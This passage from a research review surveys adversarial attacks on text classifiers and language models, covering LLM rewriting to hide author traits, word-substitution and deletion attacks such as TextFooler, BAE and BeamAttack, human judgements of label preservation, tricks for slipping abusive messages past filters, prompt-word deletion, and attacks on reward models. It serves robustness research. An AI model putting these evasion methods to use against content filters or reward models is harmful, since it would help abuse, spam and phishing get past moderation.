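The loop stops when the first model can no longer infer anything, or after a fixed number of rounds. In one example, the first round removed direct references to the writer's sex, and the second dealt with subtler language choices. With GPT-4 in both roles, accuracy across the eight traits fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. Without the explanations, GPT-4 did about ten percentage points worse after five rounds. A dedicated paraphrasing model with no such guidance gave little privacy and changed the text a good deal.

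Fifty people rated the results from 1 to 5, and Staab and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Rewritten texts scored 0.73 for preserving the meaning and 0.89 for readability, compared with 0.47 and 0.38 for masked texts. The raters saw only texts from the first three rounds, during which the meaning score fell from 0.79 to 0.67, so the texts that produced the 41.6% figure have probably lost somewhat more of their meaning.

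Gender is hard to hide with this method. Staab and colleagues describe a comment about shades of lipstick from which the rewriting had removed every mention of the writer's sex. The model still correctly guessed "female" from the topic. Whether this counts as a failure is debatable, since the model relied on a stereotype rather than evidence about this writer, but it still got the writer's gender right. Their results for location also suggest that it is harder to remove every clue to a broader category. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name the city in 1.3% of cases but the country in 46.1%.

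Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, agree that rewriting is weakest for traits with few categories, such as gender. They add something like a word importance score to the loop: a language model reads the text with a question about the trait, and the rewriting model is told to change the words that received the most attention. On open models, their full system cut inference accuracy from about 50% to below 5%. Rewriting can't explain most of that drop, since a blind guess about gender is right half the time. A second component makes the model decline to answer, and a refusal counts as a success. This component doesn't hide the trait from a human reader or from a model that answers anyway.

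Many people already have language models polish their writing for reasons other than hiding their gender. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, tested how this affects classifiers that predict writers' traits, using texts by people whose traits were known from independent information. GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini rewrote the texts with neutral prompts such as "rephrase". For gender, the classifiers' average F1 fell from 0.694 to 0.623. Guessing would score 0.495, so they lost about a third of their advantage over guessing. For age group, average F1 fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 for guessing. The classifiers were trained on unpolished text, so retraining them on polished text might recover some of the loss.

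This seems to contradict AaaD, which needed more edits for age than for gender, but the tasks were different. A teenager's blog is full of words like "school", and replacing them with synonyms barely hides the writer's age. Polishing mainly makes a casual style formal. Sourati and colleagues found that profilers more often judged writers to be older after polishing. The profilers also answered "male" more often, so polishing may disguise a woman's gender while making a man's easier to classify.

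### Rewriting or word-level edits?

No experiment in this literature compares the two approaches on the same texts, so the following figures allow only a rough comparison.

| Method | Trait | Profiler's accuracy | Evidence about meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and Knight, tweets, τ = 0.8 | Gender | 69.7% → 48.4% | A few examples |
| AaaD, tweets | Gender | 62.3% → 15.6% | Rated 2.99 on a scale of 1 to 4 (all tasks) |
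| Emmery and colleagues, unknown profiler, no checks | Gender | 94% → 42% | Examples with clear changes of meaning |
| The same, with checks | Gender | 94% → 89% | Automatic checks only |
| Staab and colleagues, five rounds | Eight traits | 86.7% → 41.6% | Rated 0.73 out of 1 (rounds one to three) |
| Sourati and colleagues, polishing | Gender | F1 0.69 → 0.62 | 87% of similarity scores above 0.95 (all texts) |

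Word-level edits produce the largest drops in accuracy, but mostly when the program can query the profiler or ignore the meaning. AaaD's rating for meaning is about 0.66 when converted to a scale of 0 to 1, close to the 0.73 for guided rewriting. But guided rewriting was tested against a stronger profiler, which could reason from the content and started with much higher accuracy. It also removed facts that revealed who the writer was, which swapping "like" for "love" never does. Guided rewriting is clearly the better choice for a writer who expects a language model to read the post. Against a simple word-counting profiler, a few replacements may be enough and may keep more of the writer's own voice.

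GPT-4 is now an old model, and Staab and colleagues warn that their results may not hold against a stronger one. Stronger models also rewrite better, so it is unclear whether they help more with hiding an author's gender or detecting it. Averages can also hide large differences between writers. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025), which studied hiding identity rather than gender, found that prompting a model to disguise a text worked well for some authors and barely at all for others. Using SHAP to find each author's most revealing habits and telling the model to change them reduced the gap.

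## Does the edited text still deserve its original label?

Deleting "not" or inserting "barely" can reverse a review's sentiment, so some of the predictions that an attack success rate counts as errors may be correct. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, point out that an attacker who didn't have to preserve the original label could fool a sentiment classifier just by replacing "amazing" with "awful".

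### One sentence, five edits

The sentence "I did not want this funny film to end" is positive. The table shows five ways to edit it by deleting or inserting one word, and how to judge a classifier that then labels the result negative.

| Edit | Result | Correct label | The answer "negative" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "funny" | I did not want this film to end. | Positive | A model error |
| Insert "very" | I did not want this very funny film to end. | Positive | A model error |
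| Delete "not" | I did want this funny film to end. | Negative | A correct change |
| Insert "barely" | I did not want this barely funny film to end. | Unclear | Undecidable |
| Insert "badly" | I did not want this funny film to end badly. | Unclear | Undecidable |

"Barely funny" would make a shorter review negative, but this reviewer also wants the film to go on, so readers could reasonably disagree about the label. Adding "badly" turns praise for the film into a hope about its plot.

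Deleting "funny" removes one of the reviewer's compliments, but the review is still positive, so an edit can lose some of the meaning and keep the label. In other tasks, an edit can keep the meaning and still change the correct label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a classifier that separates modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" may do this. Editing a text doesn't change who wrote it, so an author-gender label stays correct even if the meaning changes.

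Xu and colleagues gave crowd workers the same three options for judging sentiment. They attacked an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews of up to 50 words, adjusting three attacks until each lowered the model's accuracy from 97% to about 75%. All three attacks replace words. TextFooler uses synonyms, while HotFlip and TYC use gradients to choose replacements. The workers judged 50 edited texts from each attack and 50 unedited ones.

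| Texts | Original sentiment | Opposite sentiment | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| TextFooler | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| HotFlip | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| TYC | 33% | 33% | 34% |

Workers disagreed with the official label of an unedited review, or couldn't decide, 13% of the time (first row), so the edits account for only part of the disagreement about TextFooler's texts. Workers gave each answer about equally often for TYC's texts, as they would if they were guessing at random. Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment.

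### A beam search that can delete words

In June 2025, Fazla and colleagues published a version of BeamAttack that can delete words as well as replace them, and tested it on classifiers that detect misinformation. It works like this:

1. Rank the words by importance.
2. For the top word, make b versions of the text with replacements from a masked language model. The attack may also delete the word or leave it alone.
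3. Send the versions to the classifier and keep the k versions that lower the probability of the correct label most.
4. Move on to the next word and repeat the second step for each of the k versions, which produces about k × b new texts.
5. Stop when h versions have changed the label, and return the one most similar to the original according to BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

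Leaving a word alone is useful because a greedy attack would edit it even if no replacement helped. Against the hardest classifier in the fact-checking task, a RoBERTa model already trained on adversarial examples, the search covered 4,800 texts per step (k = 60, b = 80). But the attack ignores similarity in meaning until the last step, when it can only choose among the h texts it has already found.

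The attack did well on automatic measures. Fazla and colleagues tested it on three classifiers for each of five tasks, and it succeeded on 80% to 100% of texts, depending on the classifier and task. They report an overall success rate of 97% in their analysis but "over 99%" in their abstract. On fact-checking, it succeeded on every text with all three classifiers. Texts edited to attack the RoBERTa model had an average score of 0.84 out of 1 on BLEURT, which measures how close their meaning is to the original.

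By contrast, human judges at the 2024 competition for which the team first built the attack found that only 7% of the samples they judged kept their original meaning. In 63% the meaning had changed, and 30% were nonsensical. All the judged samples came from the fact-checking task, and 96% targeted the RoBERTa model.

In fact-checking, changing a single name or verb produces a different claim. Many such edits would not change whether a film review is positive or negative, so the 7% probably understates how well the attack would preserve sentiment labels. The judges also assessed whether the edits kept the original meaning, which is a stricter requirement than keeping the label.

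Fazla and colleagues blame the 63% on the masked language model, which may suggest the opposite of the original word. They suspect that deletions also contributed significantly to the nonsensical texts, but have not shown this. The two problems they described after examining those texts both involved replacements. Some broke the grammar, while others were grammatical but made no sense, as when "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants". Running the attack without deletions and asking the same judges again would show how much of the nonsense comes from missing words.

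### Can people do better?

If the algorithms just edit clumsily, a person should be able to fool a classifier without changing a review's meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) asked 43 crowd workers to try this on 170 IMDB reviews. The workers could replace words but not delete or insert them. The classifier was a RoBERTa model with 93.8% accuracy. Colours showed the workers how important each word was to the classifier, and they saw its new prediction after every change.

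The workers fooled the classifier 86% of the time when they could use any replacements, but 49% of the time when they had to preserve the meaning and grammar. Experienced language researchers did even worse under the same restrictions.

Mozes and colleagues then ran four algorithms on the same 170 reviews and had other people rate the sentiment of all the results. In the table, "Sentiment kept" covers only reviews that fooled the classifier. The fourth column, which is not in the paper, is the product of the second and third.

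| Attacker | Success rate | Sentiment kept | Fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| BAE, replace | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| PSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |

The figures in the fourth column are somewhat too high because Mozes and colleagues left out 80 undecidable texts, whose average rating fell exactly in the middle of the scale.

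People were the worst at keeping the sentiment. Raters recognised the original sentiment 90% of the time when people's edits failed to fool the classifier, but 58% of the time when the edits succeeded. Many of the successes therefore seem to have come from changing the opinion in the text. The coloured words may have encouraged this, since the words that matter most to a sentiment classifier often express the sentiment.

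Among the edited texts that fooled the classifier and kept their sentiment, raters found no significant difference in naturalness between those by people and those by any of the algorithms. People added grammatical errors to 35% of the reviews, compared with 92% for BAE. They needed only 11 queries, not counting the ones that produced the colours, but took almost two hours on average.

One negative review called a film "one of the dullest movies" the reviewer had ever seen. The human attacker changed "dullest" to "simplest" (and "boggles" to "amazes"), TextFooler changed it to "neatest", and PSO changed it to "deepest". All three versions fooled the classifier. "Neatest" would be praise on its own, but the raters read the whole review and scored all three versions between 1.0 and 1.4 out of 5 for sentiment, which is very negative.

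TextFooler's 92% is good evidence that not all successful attacks change the opinion a review expresses. On these reviews, most of its successes exposed real mistakes by an otherwise very accurate classifier.

Edited texts are less likely to keep their original label when they are short. Dyrmishi and colleagues surveyed 378 people about texts of no more than 50 words, taken from film and business reviews. Across nine attacks, readers gave 71.9% of the edited texts their original label, 17 percentage points less than for unedited texts. BAE and CLARE had the lowest rates, and a genetic algorithm had the highest, at 87.5%. The rates were 63.5% for PSO and 85.9% for TextFooler, both lower than in the experiment with IMDB reviews. Length probably explains much of the difference, because a longer review contains more evidence to outweigh a misleading word.

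Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the number of changed words made no measurable difference to whether readers still chose the original label. Limiting the number of edits therefore does little to protect the label. More edits did make a text less clear and more suspicious. Readers thought a computer had altered 60% of the edited texts and 21% of the originals. The study covered mostly replacements, and the researchers warn that people may react differently to insertions and deletions.

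### How much success survives stricter rules

Readers may recognise a review's sentiment without agreeing that the edits kept its meaning. Morris and colleagues showed people the original and edited texts together and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They avoided asking how "similar" the texts were because people may call two texts similar just because few words differ. TextFooler's edits to IMDB reviews averaged 3.41, between "not sure" and "agree". In one shorter review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

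Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules until people agreed, on average, that the edits preserved the meaning. They raised the minimum similarity between a replacement and the old word from 0.5 to 0.9, and required the edited text to have a similarity of at least 0.98 to the original. A grammar checker rejected edits that added errors. The table shows the success rate against BERT, including the rate when they removed one of the new rules.

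| Rules | IMDB | Yelp | Film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| All three strict rules | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| No word-similarity rule | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| No sentence-similarity rule | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| No grammar rule | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

The 13.9% is best read as the share of IMDB reviews on which this search could still fool BERT under rules strict enough to satisfy most readers. The share that have an edit that fools BERT and keeps the label may be higher, because strict thresholds also block harmless edits and the attack considers only synonyms.

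The third row suggests that deletions and insertions would be hard to filter automatically. The word-similarity rule accounted for most of the drop in TextFooler's success rate, but it compares an old word with a new one, so only the other two rules could apply to deletions and insertions. On IMDB, those two rules together did not lower the success rate at all. Morris and colleagues tested only synonym attacks, so it is an inference that human readers are even more necessary for judging deletions and insertions.

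Loose rules can also make one attack look better than another. The TextFooler paper reported a higher success rate for its attack than for an earlier genetic algorithm. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same rules, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often, but it needed more than 40 times as many queries. Its success rate was 95.0%, against 91.1% for TextFooler's search, under TextFooler's original rules, and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones.

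### Attackers who don't mind being noticed

A person trying to get abuse past a filter has little reason to hide the edits. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao et al., 2022) compares two ways of disguising an offensive sentence. One splits the swearword with a space and adds "peace peace peace" at the end, which looks ridiculous but leaves the insult in place. The other, the synonym attack PWWS, replaces the rude words with obscure ones and leaves a sentence that hardly anyone would understand.

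Chen and colleagues rank an attacker's goals. The primary goals are to fool the detector, preserve the harmful message and use few queries, while small edits and good writing are secondary. Under this ranking, edits need not be subtle, but an attack must still preserve the label, because a hateful message that readers no longer find hateful is useless to its sender.

They also built an attack from tricks that anyone could use. It inserts distracting words at the start or end of the message, chosen because they are common in harmless texts, and then misspells or splits random words until the predicted label changes. It needs only the classifier's decision, not its probabilities. On a dataset of hateful and offensive tweets, it succeeded 72% of the time with about 19 queries per tweet, while BERT-ATTACK succeeded 57% of the time with 139. But on one collection of spam emails, it succeeded only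 1.1% of the time.

Other attackers do have to avoid suspicion. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, give fake reviews and phishing emails as examples, since these must get past a filter and then convince a reader. They argue that suspicion is a matter of degree. If "graced with the kind of social texture" becomes "gaced with the kind of social texture", readers will probably assume a typing error. They are much more likely to suspect a program if the review contains "complied with the kind of social textures" and, later, "usa childish comedies". A seller who posts fake reviews would care about this difference, but a developer looking for a classifier's mistakes might not.

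### Edits that should change the label

Label-changing edits are failures for an attack, but they make a useful test for under-sensitivity, such as ignoring a deleted "not".

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, propose that the experts who create a dataset also make small edits to its test examples that usually change the correct label. An original and its edited versions form a contrast set. The experts work without seeing a model's predictions, so that the edits don't target one model's quirks. Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples almost the methodological opposite, because those are meant to change the model's prediction without changing the correct label.

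The researchers edited 488 IMDB reviews. In one negative review, they changed "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection with the audience" to "creates a deep connection with the audience". BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original test set and 84.2% on the edited reviews. Researchers who had not written the edits also classified a sample, and scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited reviews, so the edits made little difference to people.

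They also measured consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every version right. BERT scored 77.8% on IMDB, so it got at least one version wrong in 22.2% of the pairs. Its error rates were 6.2% on original reviews and 15.8% on edited ones, which add up to 22.0%. If the 6.2% rate also holds for these 488 reviews, BERT almost never got both versions wrong. Because the two versions have opposite labels, getting exactly one right means giving both the same label. BERT's prediction therefore stayed the same in roughly a fifth of the pairs, even though the opinion was reversed. These edited reviews are complete and have a clear correct label, unlike the remnants that input reduction produces.

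A good score on contrast sets is weaker evidence than a bad one. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that experts can write only a few of the possible edits to each text, so a model that does well on those may still fail on others.

Label-changing edits can also serve as training data. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) introduced IMDB reviews that people had edited to reverse the sentiment, along with similar edits for an inference task. On the inference task, a model trained on 500,000 ordinary examples got 64.3% of the edited test examples right. A model trained on 8,300 examples, most of them edited, got 67.1%, but it got 73.5% of ordinary examples right, compared with 90.4% for the first model.

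The benefit of training on edited reviews depends on how varied the edits are. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that workers who rely on simple patterns may change only a few of the features that determine the label. If they reversed most reviews by adding or deleting "not", for example, a classifier could learn to rely on "not" and still miss "barely".

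## How robust do current models look on benchmark datasets?

Most published robustness figures come from toolkits, which run ready-made attacks on any classifier the user supplies. Two open-source examples are TextAttack and OpenAttack. To get a figure, the user makes five choices:

1. A sample of texts with known labels, such as 1,000 film-review sentences.
2. A victim classifier, meaning one particular set of trained weights and not just "BERT".
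3. An attack, which fixes the permitted edits and the search method.
4. Constraints, such as a minimum semantic similarity score or a maximum share of changed words.
5. A query budget, after which the attack gives up on a text.

The toolkit then attacks the texts one by one. It reports accuracy before and after, the share of words changed and the average number of queries.

Each choice can change the result. Stricter constraints cut TextFooler's success rate on IMDB reviews from 85% to 14%, as described earlier. Sample size matters too. If an attack succeeds on a share p of n texts, the 95% margin of error is roughly

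1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a success rate of 50%, that is 10 percentage points with 100 texts and 3 points with 1,000.

A low success rate is also weaker evidence of robustness than a high one is of vulnerability. Each successful attack produces an edit that changes the label, but a better search might have found such an edit where the attack failed.

### One attack, many results

Reported figures for BAE, the 2020 attack that fills masks with BERT's suggestions, vary considerably. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) reran BAE in TextAttack as a baseline for their own attack. The table compares their results with older ones. The rates for Garg and Ramakrishnan and for Singh and colleagues are calculated from accuracies before and after the attack.

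| Who ran BAE | Texts | Victim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and Ramakrishnan, replace | MR film-review sentences | BERT | 48% |
| Garg and Ramakrishnan, replace and insert | MR film-review sentences | BERT | 77% |
| Singh and colleagues | MR film-review sentences | BERT | 57% |
| Singh and colleagues | MR film-review sentences | LSTM | 68% |
| Singh and colleagues | News articles, by topic | BERT | 14% |
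| Ni and colleagues | IMDB reviews | BERT-type | 80% |
| Mozes and colleagues, replace | 170 IMDB reviews | RoBERTa | 43% |

Reported success rates for BAE range from 14% to 80%. The lowest is for news topic classification, where one word rarely changes the topic. The two IMDB results differ by 37 points, although both attacked models were about 93% accurate before the attack. The reviews, the model weights and possibly the constraints were different, and the published figures aren't enough to determine how much each contributed to the gap.

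Singh and colleagues don't state which of BAE's four modes they used. It was probably replacement, because every BAE example they print has as many words as the original, and they count changes with a measure that requires texts of equal length. They describe one edit, "Congress Passes Bill" to "Congress senate Bill", as an insertion, but it replaces "Passes" with "senate". Even assuming they used replacement, their 57% is nine points above the original result for the same dataset and type of model. Their BERT had different weights, and TextAttack's version of BAE may not match the original code exactly.

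A comparison within one paper is safer, but only if the attacks follow the same rules. Singh and colleagues' own attack, GAversary, is a genetic algorithm that replaces randomly chosen words with others that fit the context. This is what it did on the film-review sentences:

| Victim | Accuracy before | After BAE | After A2T | After GAversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 76.8% | 27.6% | 44.3% | 5.8% |
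| LSTM | 77.9% | 25.0% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| BERT | 84.2% | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% |

GAversary looks much stronger, but it has no limit on semantic similarity and no part-of-speech rule. Against BERT it changed 21% of the words, compared with 14% for BAE. One of its sentences contains "the numerals from the real-life story to describes themselves". Some of its lead therefore comes from looser constraints, but the experiment can't separate their effect from that of a better search.

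Query counts don't capture all the work an attack takes. Against the convolutional network, GAversary needed more queries per text than BAE (92 versus 59), but it finished in 66 seconds while BAE took 666. BAE has to run a language model to propose its words, and the query count doesn't include that work.

### Public classifiers in 2024

Many developers download a finished classifier instead of training one. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, hosted 45,688 text classifiers. The 20 most popular accounted for 86% of a month's downloads, so a weakness in one of them could affect many users.

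Qin and colleagues tested 20 models with six attacks from OpenAttack. They took 100 texts from each of four datasets: SST-2, IMDB, another set of film reviews and Amazon product reviews. Across all attacks and datasets, the average attack success rate against each model was between 30% and 78%, with an overall average of 52.7%. The synonym attacks TextFooler and PWWS did best. None of the six attacks works mainly by deleting or inserting whole words.

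These figures are less informative about sentiment classifiers than they seem. The 20 models were not the 20 most popular, and at least nine had fewer than 300 downloads a month. Several were not English sentiment classifiers. They included a detector of harassment in Spanish tweets, a Japanese sentiment model and a model that sorts company news by environmental, social and governance themes. An English film review has no correct label for some of these models, so it is unclear what a "wrong" prediction means.

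The study's finding about fine-tuning, or further training an existing model for a new purpose, has the same problem. In all eight pairs of BERT-type models, the fine-tuned version was easier to fool than the original, by an average of 17 points. The two largest increases in vulnerability, both above 30 points, were for the Spanish harassment detector and the governance model. Fine-tuning had also changed the language or the task of these two models, which may explain much of the increase. Two pairs with a different architecture, Electra, became harder to fool, but two pairs are too few to recommend an architecture.

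The finding that attacks often also work on fine-tuned models is more useful in practice. Of the texts that fooled an original model, 79% also fooled its fine-tuned version (71% according to the paper's introduction). An attacker who knows which public model a company started from can therefore prepare attacks on their own copy of that model.

The 2024 study is now mainly of historical interest, since it covers small classifiers and mostly older attacks. Such classifiers look no more robust in newer tests where the attacker can search for edits. In the 2026 BAE rerun, BERT's accuracy still fell from 84% to 36%. A small classifier looked much more robust in a test without any search. Karanam and Bhargav (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, edited about 200 short reviews by fixed rules and gave them to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT,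 fine-tuned on SST-2. Its prediction stayed the same for every review after synonym replacement, for 98.5% after typing errors and for 96.5% after changes in word order.

### Random edits and chosen edits

The two kinds of test answer different questions. Let E be the set of permitted edits to a text that the classifier labels correctly. A test with random edits estimates

noise error = share of the edits in E that change the label

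while an attack tries to establish

worst-case error = 1 if any edit in E changes the label, and 0 otherwise

If 12 of the 1,200 possible single edits to a 19-word message change the classifier's label, one random edit succeeds 1% of the time, and the classifier looks almost perfectly robust. But an attacker who can try all 1,200 edits will always succeed, and one who makes 100 random attempts has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of finding at least one that works.

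Noise error is the right measure for a company worried about careless typing, while worst-case error matters when somebody is trying to cause a wrong label and can make repeated attempts. No attack searches every possible edit, so published results give only the worst case found, and the true worst-case error may be higher.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, isolated the effect of choosing the new words. They picked random positions in Wikipedia passages, used gradients to find 50 promising replacements for each position, and kept the one that raised the language model's loss most. For comparison, they put random words or word pieces at the same positions. The chosen replacements disrupted the output more in all six models tested (four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models). This supports the general distinction between chosen and random replacements,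 but the loss measures how well a model predicts the passage, and the experiment did not measure how often a sentiment label would change.

### Language models on Polish reviews

In the Polish proxy-model study, which used a small classifier to rank words, Chrabąszcz and colleagues prompted three open language models to classify texts: Bielik, which was built for Polish, and the multilingual Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For sentiment, they used three sets of reviews, one of purchases on the shopping site Allegro, graded from 1 to 5, one of medicine and hotels, and one of products and universities.

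The table gives the success rate for related-word substitution, the only one of the ten kinds of edit that swaps one word for another, and the average over all ten. The averages are calculated from the published rates. Each rate combines tests with different numbers of edited words.

| Model | Reviews | Accuracy before | Related words | All ten edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik | Allegro | 50% | 14.5% | 15.7% |
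| Bielik | Medicine and hotels | 40% | 24.2% | 25.0% |
| Bielik | Products and universities | 33% | 30.7% | 34.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Allegro | 49% | 10.3% | 13.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Medicine and hotels | 68% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Mistral 7B | Products and universities | 66% | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Allegro | 47% | 22.1% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Medicine and hotels | 69% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Products and universities | 67% | 7.0% | 10.2% |

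The models were easiest to fool where they were already least accurate. Bielik classified only a third of the product and university reviews correctly, and many of those correct answers were probably so marginal that any disturbance could change them. Allegro's five grades also make it easy to change the label without changing the opinion. One successful edit moved a review from grade 1 to grade 2, although the text still described the product as a typical fake of poor quality.

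Chrabąszcz and colleagues treat an attack success rate above 5% as a sign of vulnerability. Mistral stays below 5% for all ten edits on medicine and hotel reviews, which is a good result for a small model working in Polish. The test does not measure the worst case, because the edit positions came from the small classifier and nobody searched for the replacements most likely to change Mistral's predictions. The related words can also change the meaning of the text, because their source lists more general terms and names of parts as well as synonyms.

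### Commercial models and missing words

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, including the commercial Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on six sets of multiple-choice questions about subjects such as science, mathematics and logic. Both models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. One of the word-level edits deletes stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". The others add typing errors or spaces, or split and merge words.

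| Model | Accuracy before | Loss without stop words | Loss with typing errors | Loss with extra spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.6 points | 4.3 points | 6.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 8.3 points | 9.3 points | 4.5 points |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 5.1 points | 7.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.0 points | 7.5 points | 5.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 6.2 points | 9.3 points | 9.4 points |

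Removing stop words hurt GPT-5 more than the 8-billion-parameter Llama, so model size gave little protection. However, Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and more reasoning might have helped. In a separate test with three word-level edits, asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

An average loss can hide larger changes, because an edit may turn some wrong answers into right ones. Romanou and colleagues therefore give every question in several versions and split the variance of the results, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

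total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

If a model correctly answers all four versions of one question but only two of the four versions of another, the variance between questions is 0.0625 and the average variance within them is 0.125, so wording accounts for two-thirds of the total. In the actual tests, which also included edits such as paraphrases and added quotation marks, this share was about half for most open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because each version ran only once, so an answer that would have varied even with the same wording counts as sensitivity to wording.

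These results measure tolerance of noise, since Romanou and colleagues didn't choose the edits to make any model fail. They also don't carry over to sentiment. Romanou and colleagues checked samples of the edited questions and found that the edits almost never removed information needed for the answer. In a review, however, a small word such as "not" or "but" can decide the label, so deleting it may reverse the opinion.

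### Deleting words from the instructions

A language model that classifies reviews receives the developer's instructions along with each review, and an attacker who writes reviews normally controls only the review. Deleting a word from one review changes the evidence for that review's label, but deleting "sentiment" from the instruction "Classify the sentiment of this review" changes the task for every review.

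In *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) split prompts into parts, such as the role ("You are a medical expert"), the directive that states the task, background information, and examples. They then deleted words from one part at a time and tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and three open models on medical questions, translation, password strength and programming.

Deleting words from the directive gave an average attack success rate of 61.3%, compared with 54.7% in the control group, where the edits left the meaningful parts of the prompt alone. The best estimate of the extra harm from these deletions is therefore about seven percentage points. Deleting words from the role gave 52.1%, slightly less than the control. Removing the whole directive, which left the model without a stated task, raised the rate to 84.7%. These rates are calculated over all samples,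 so they may include many tasks that the models would have failed with the original prompt.

Zheng and colleagues also report higher rates after filtering, including 69.4% for words deleted from the directive. The filter keeps the 20% of edited prompts whose perplexity rose most compared with the original. They describe it as a way to keep the edits plausible, but these prompts should be the least natural ones, so the unfiltered figures are the better guide.

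None of these tasks was sentiment or emotion classification. The results can help a developer see which part of a prompt needs the most care, but they don't measure how easily an edited review can fool the model.

### Whole-word edits to sentiment in 2026

Tests from 2026 that delete or insert whole words in sentiment or emotion texts are hard to find, especially for recent language models. In the closest deletion experiments, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed every word of a given class and did not search for the most damaging deletion. The 2026 insertion test used trigger phrases chosen to fool the model, but that model was a conventional classifier.

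Karanam and Bhargav also tested insertion by adding a negation to each review. For example, "The movie was good" becomes "The movie was not good", which should change the label. DistilBERT's label changed in only 28.5% of cases. This is a poor result because the test measures under-sensitivity, where a robust classifier should change its label.

The true failure rate is probably lower. When experts rewrote IMDB reviews to reverse the opinion, BERT kept its old answer in only about a fifth of the pairs. Karanam and Bhargav inserted the negations with templates, and their procedure doesn't include a human check of the new labels. A "not" in the wrong clause of a mixed review may leave the overall opinion unchanged, in which case the classifier would be right to keep its answer. Their result is also for a small model from 2019, and a recent language model may handle negation much better.

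The missing experiment would be easy to run for single deletions. The Emotion test set has 2,000 messages of about 19 words each, so trying every one-word deletion would take about 38,000 queries, plus 2,000 for the originals. This would give the exact worst case for one deletion. Human readers would still need to judge whether each successful deletion had changed the emotion, and repeated runs of the unedited messages would be needed to measure how often the model's answer changes without any edit. Insertion is much harder to cover. With 20 places for a new word and a vocabulary of 30,000, a single message has 600,000 possible insertions, so any practical test would again give only the worst case among the edits tried.

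## What makes a classifier harder to fool, and what can be guaranteed?

Developers can defend a classifier by training it on edited texts, adding a second model that flags suspicious inputs, or replacing its single prediction with a vote over many altered copies of the text. Researchers can judge the first two defenses only by trying known attacks. Voting can also provide a certificate, which guarantees that no edit within a stated edit distance changes the prediction for a given text.

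### Training on edited texts

Adversarial training means retraining a classifier on edited texts with their original labels, as Samanta and Mehta did in 2017. It usually improves accuracy on texts edited in similar ways, but some attacks still fool the classifier, as Arockiaraj and colleagues found with their trigger phrases.

An attacker is free to use other edits, so the gain is worth much more if it carries over to them. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* tested this in February 2026 on models that score texts instead of labelling them. One of these is a reward model, which rates a language model's answers. The attacker edits the worse of two answers, for up to 512 steps, until it outscores the better one. In a separate test, the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence into the better answer and succeeds if its score rises. For edited words and inserted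 sentences, training adds a penalty whenever an edited text x′ scores higher than the original x:

penalty = w · max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

Here, s is the model's score and w is the weight on the penalty. The table shows the attack success rate against the reward model, with the average number of steps in brackets. Failed attacks count as 512 steps. "Simple edits" include deleting, duplicating and swapping words, as well as typing errors.

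| Trained on | Simple edits | Swaps chosen by gradient | Swaps from a masked language model | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
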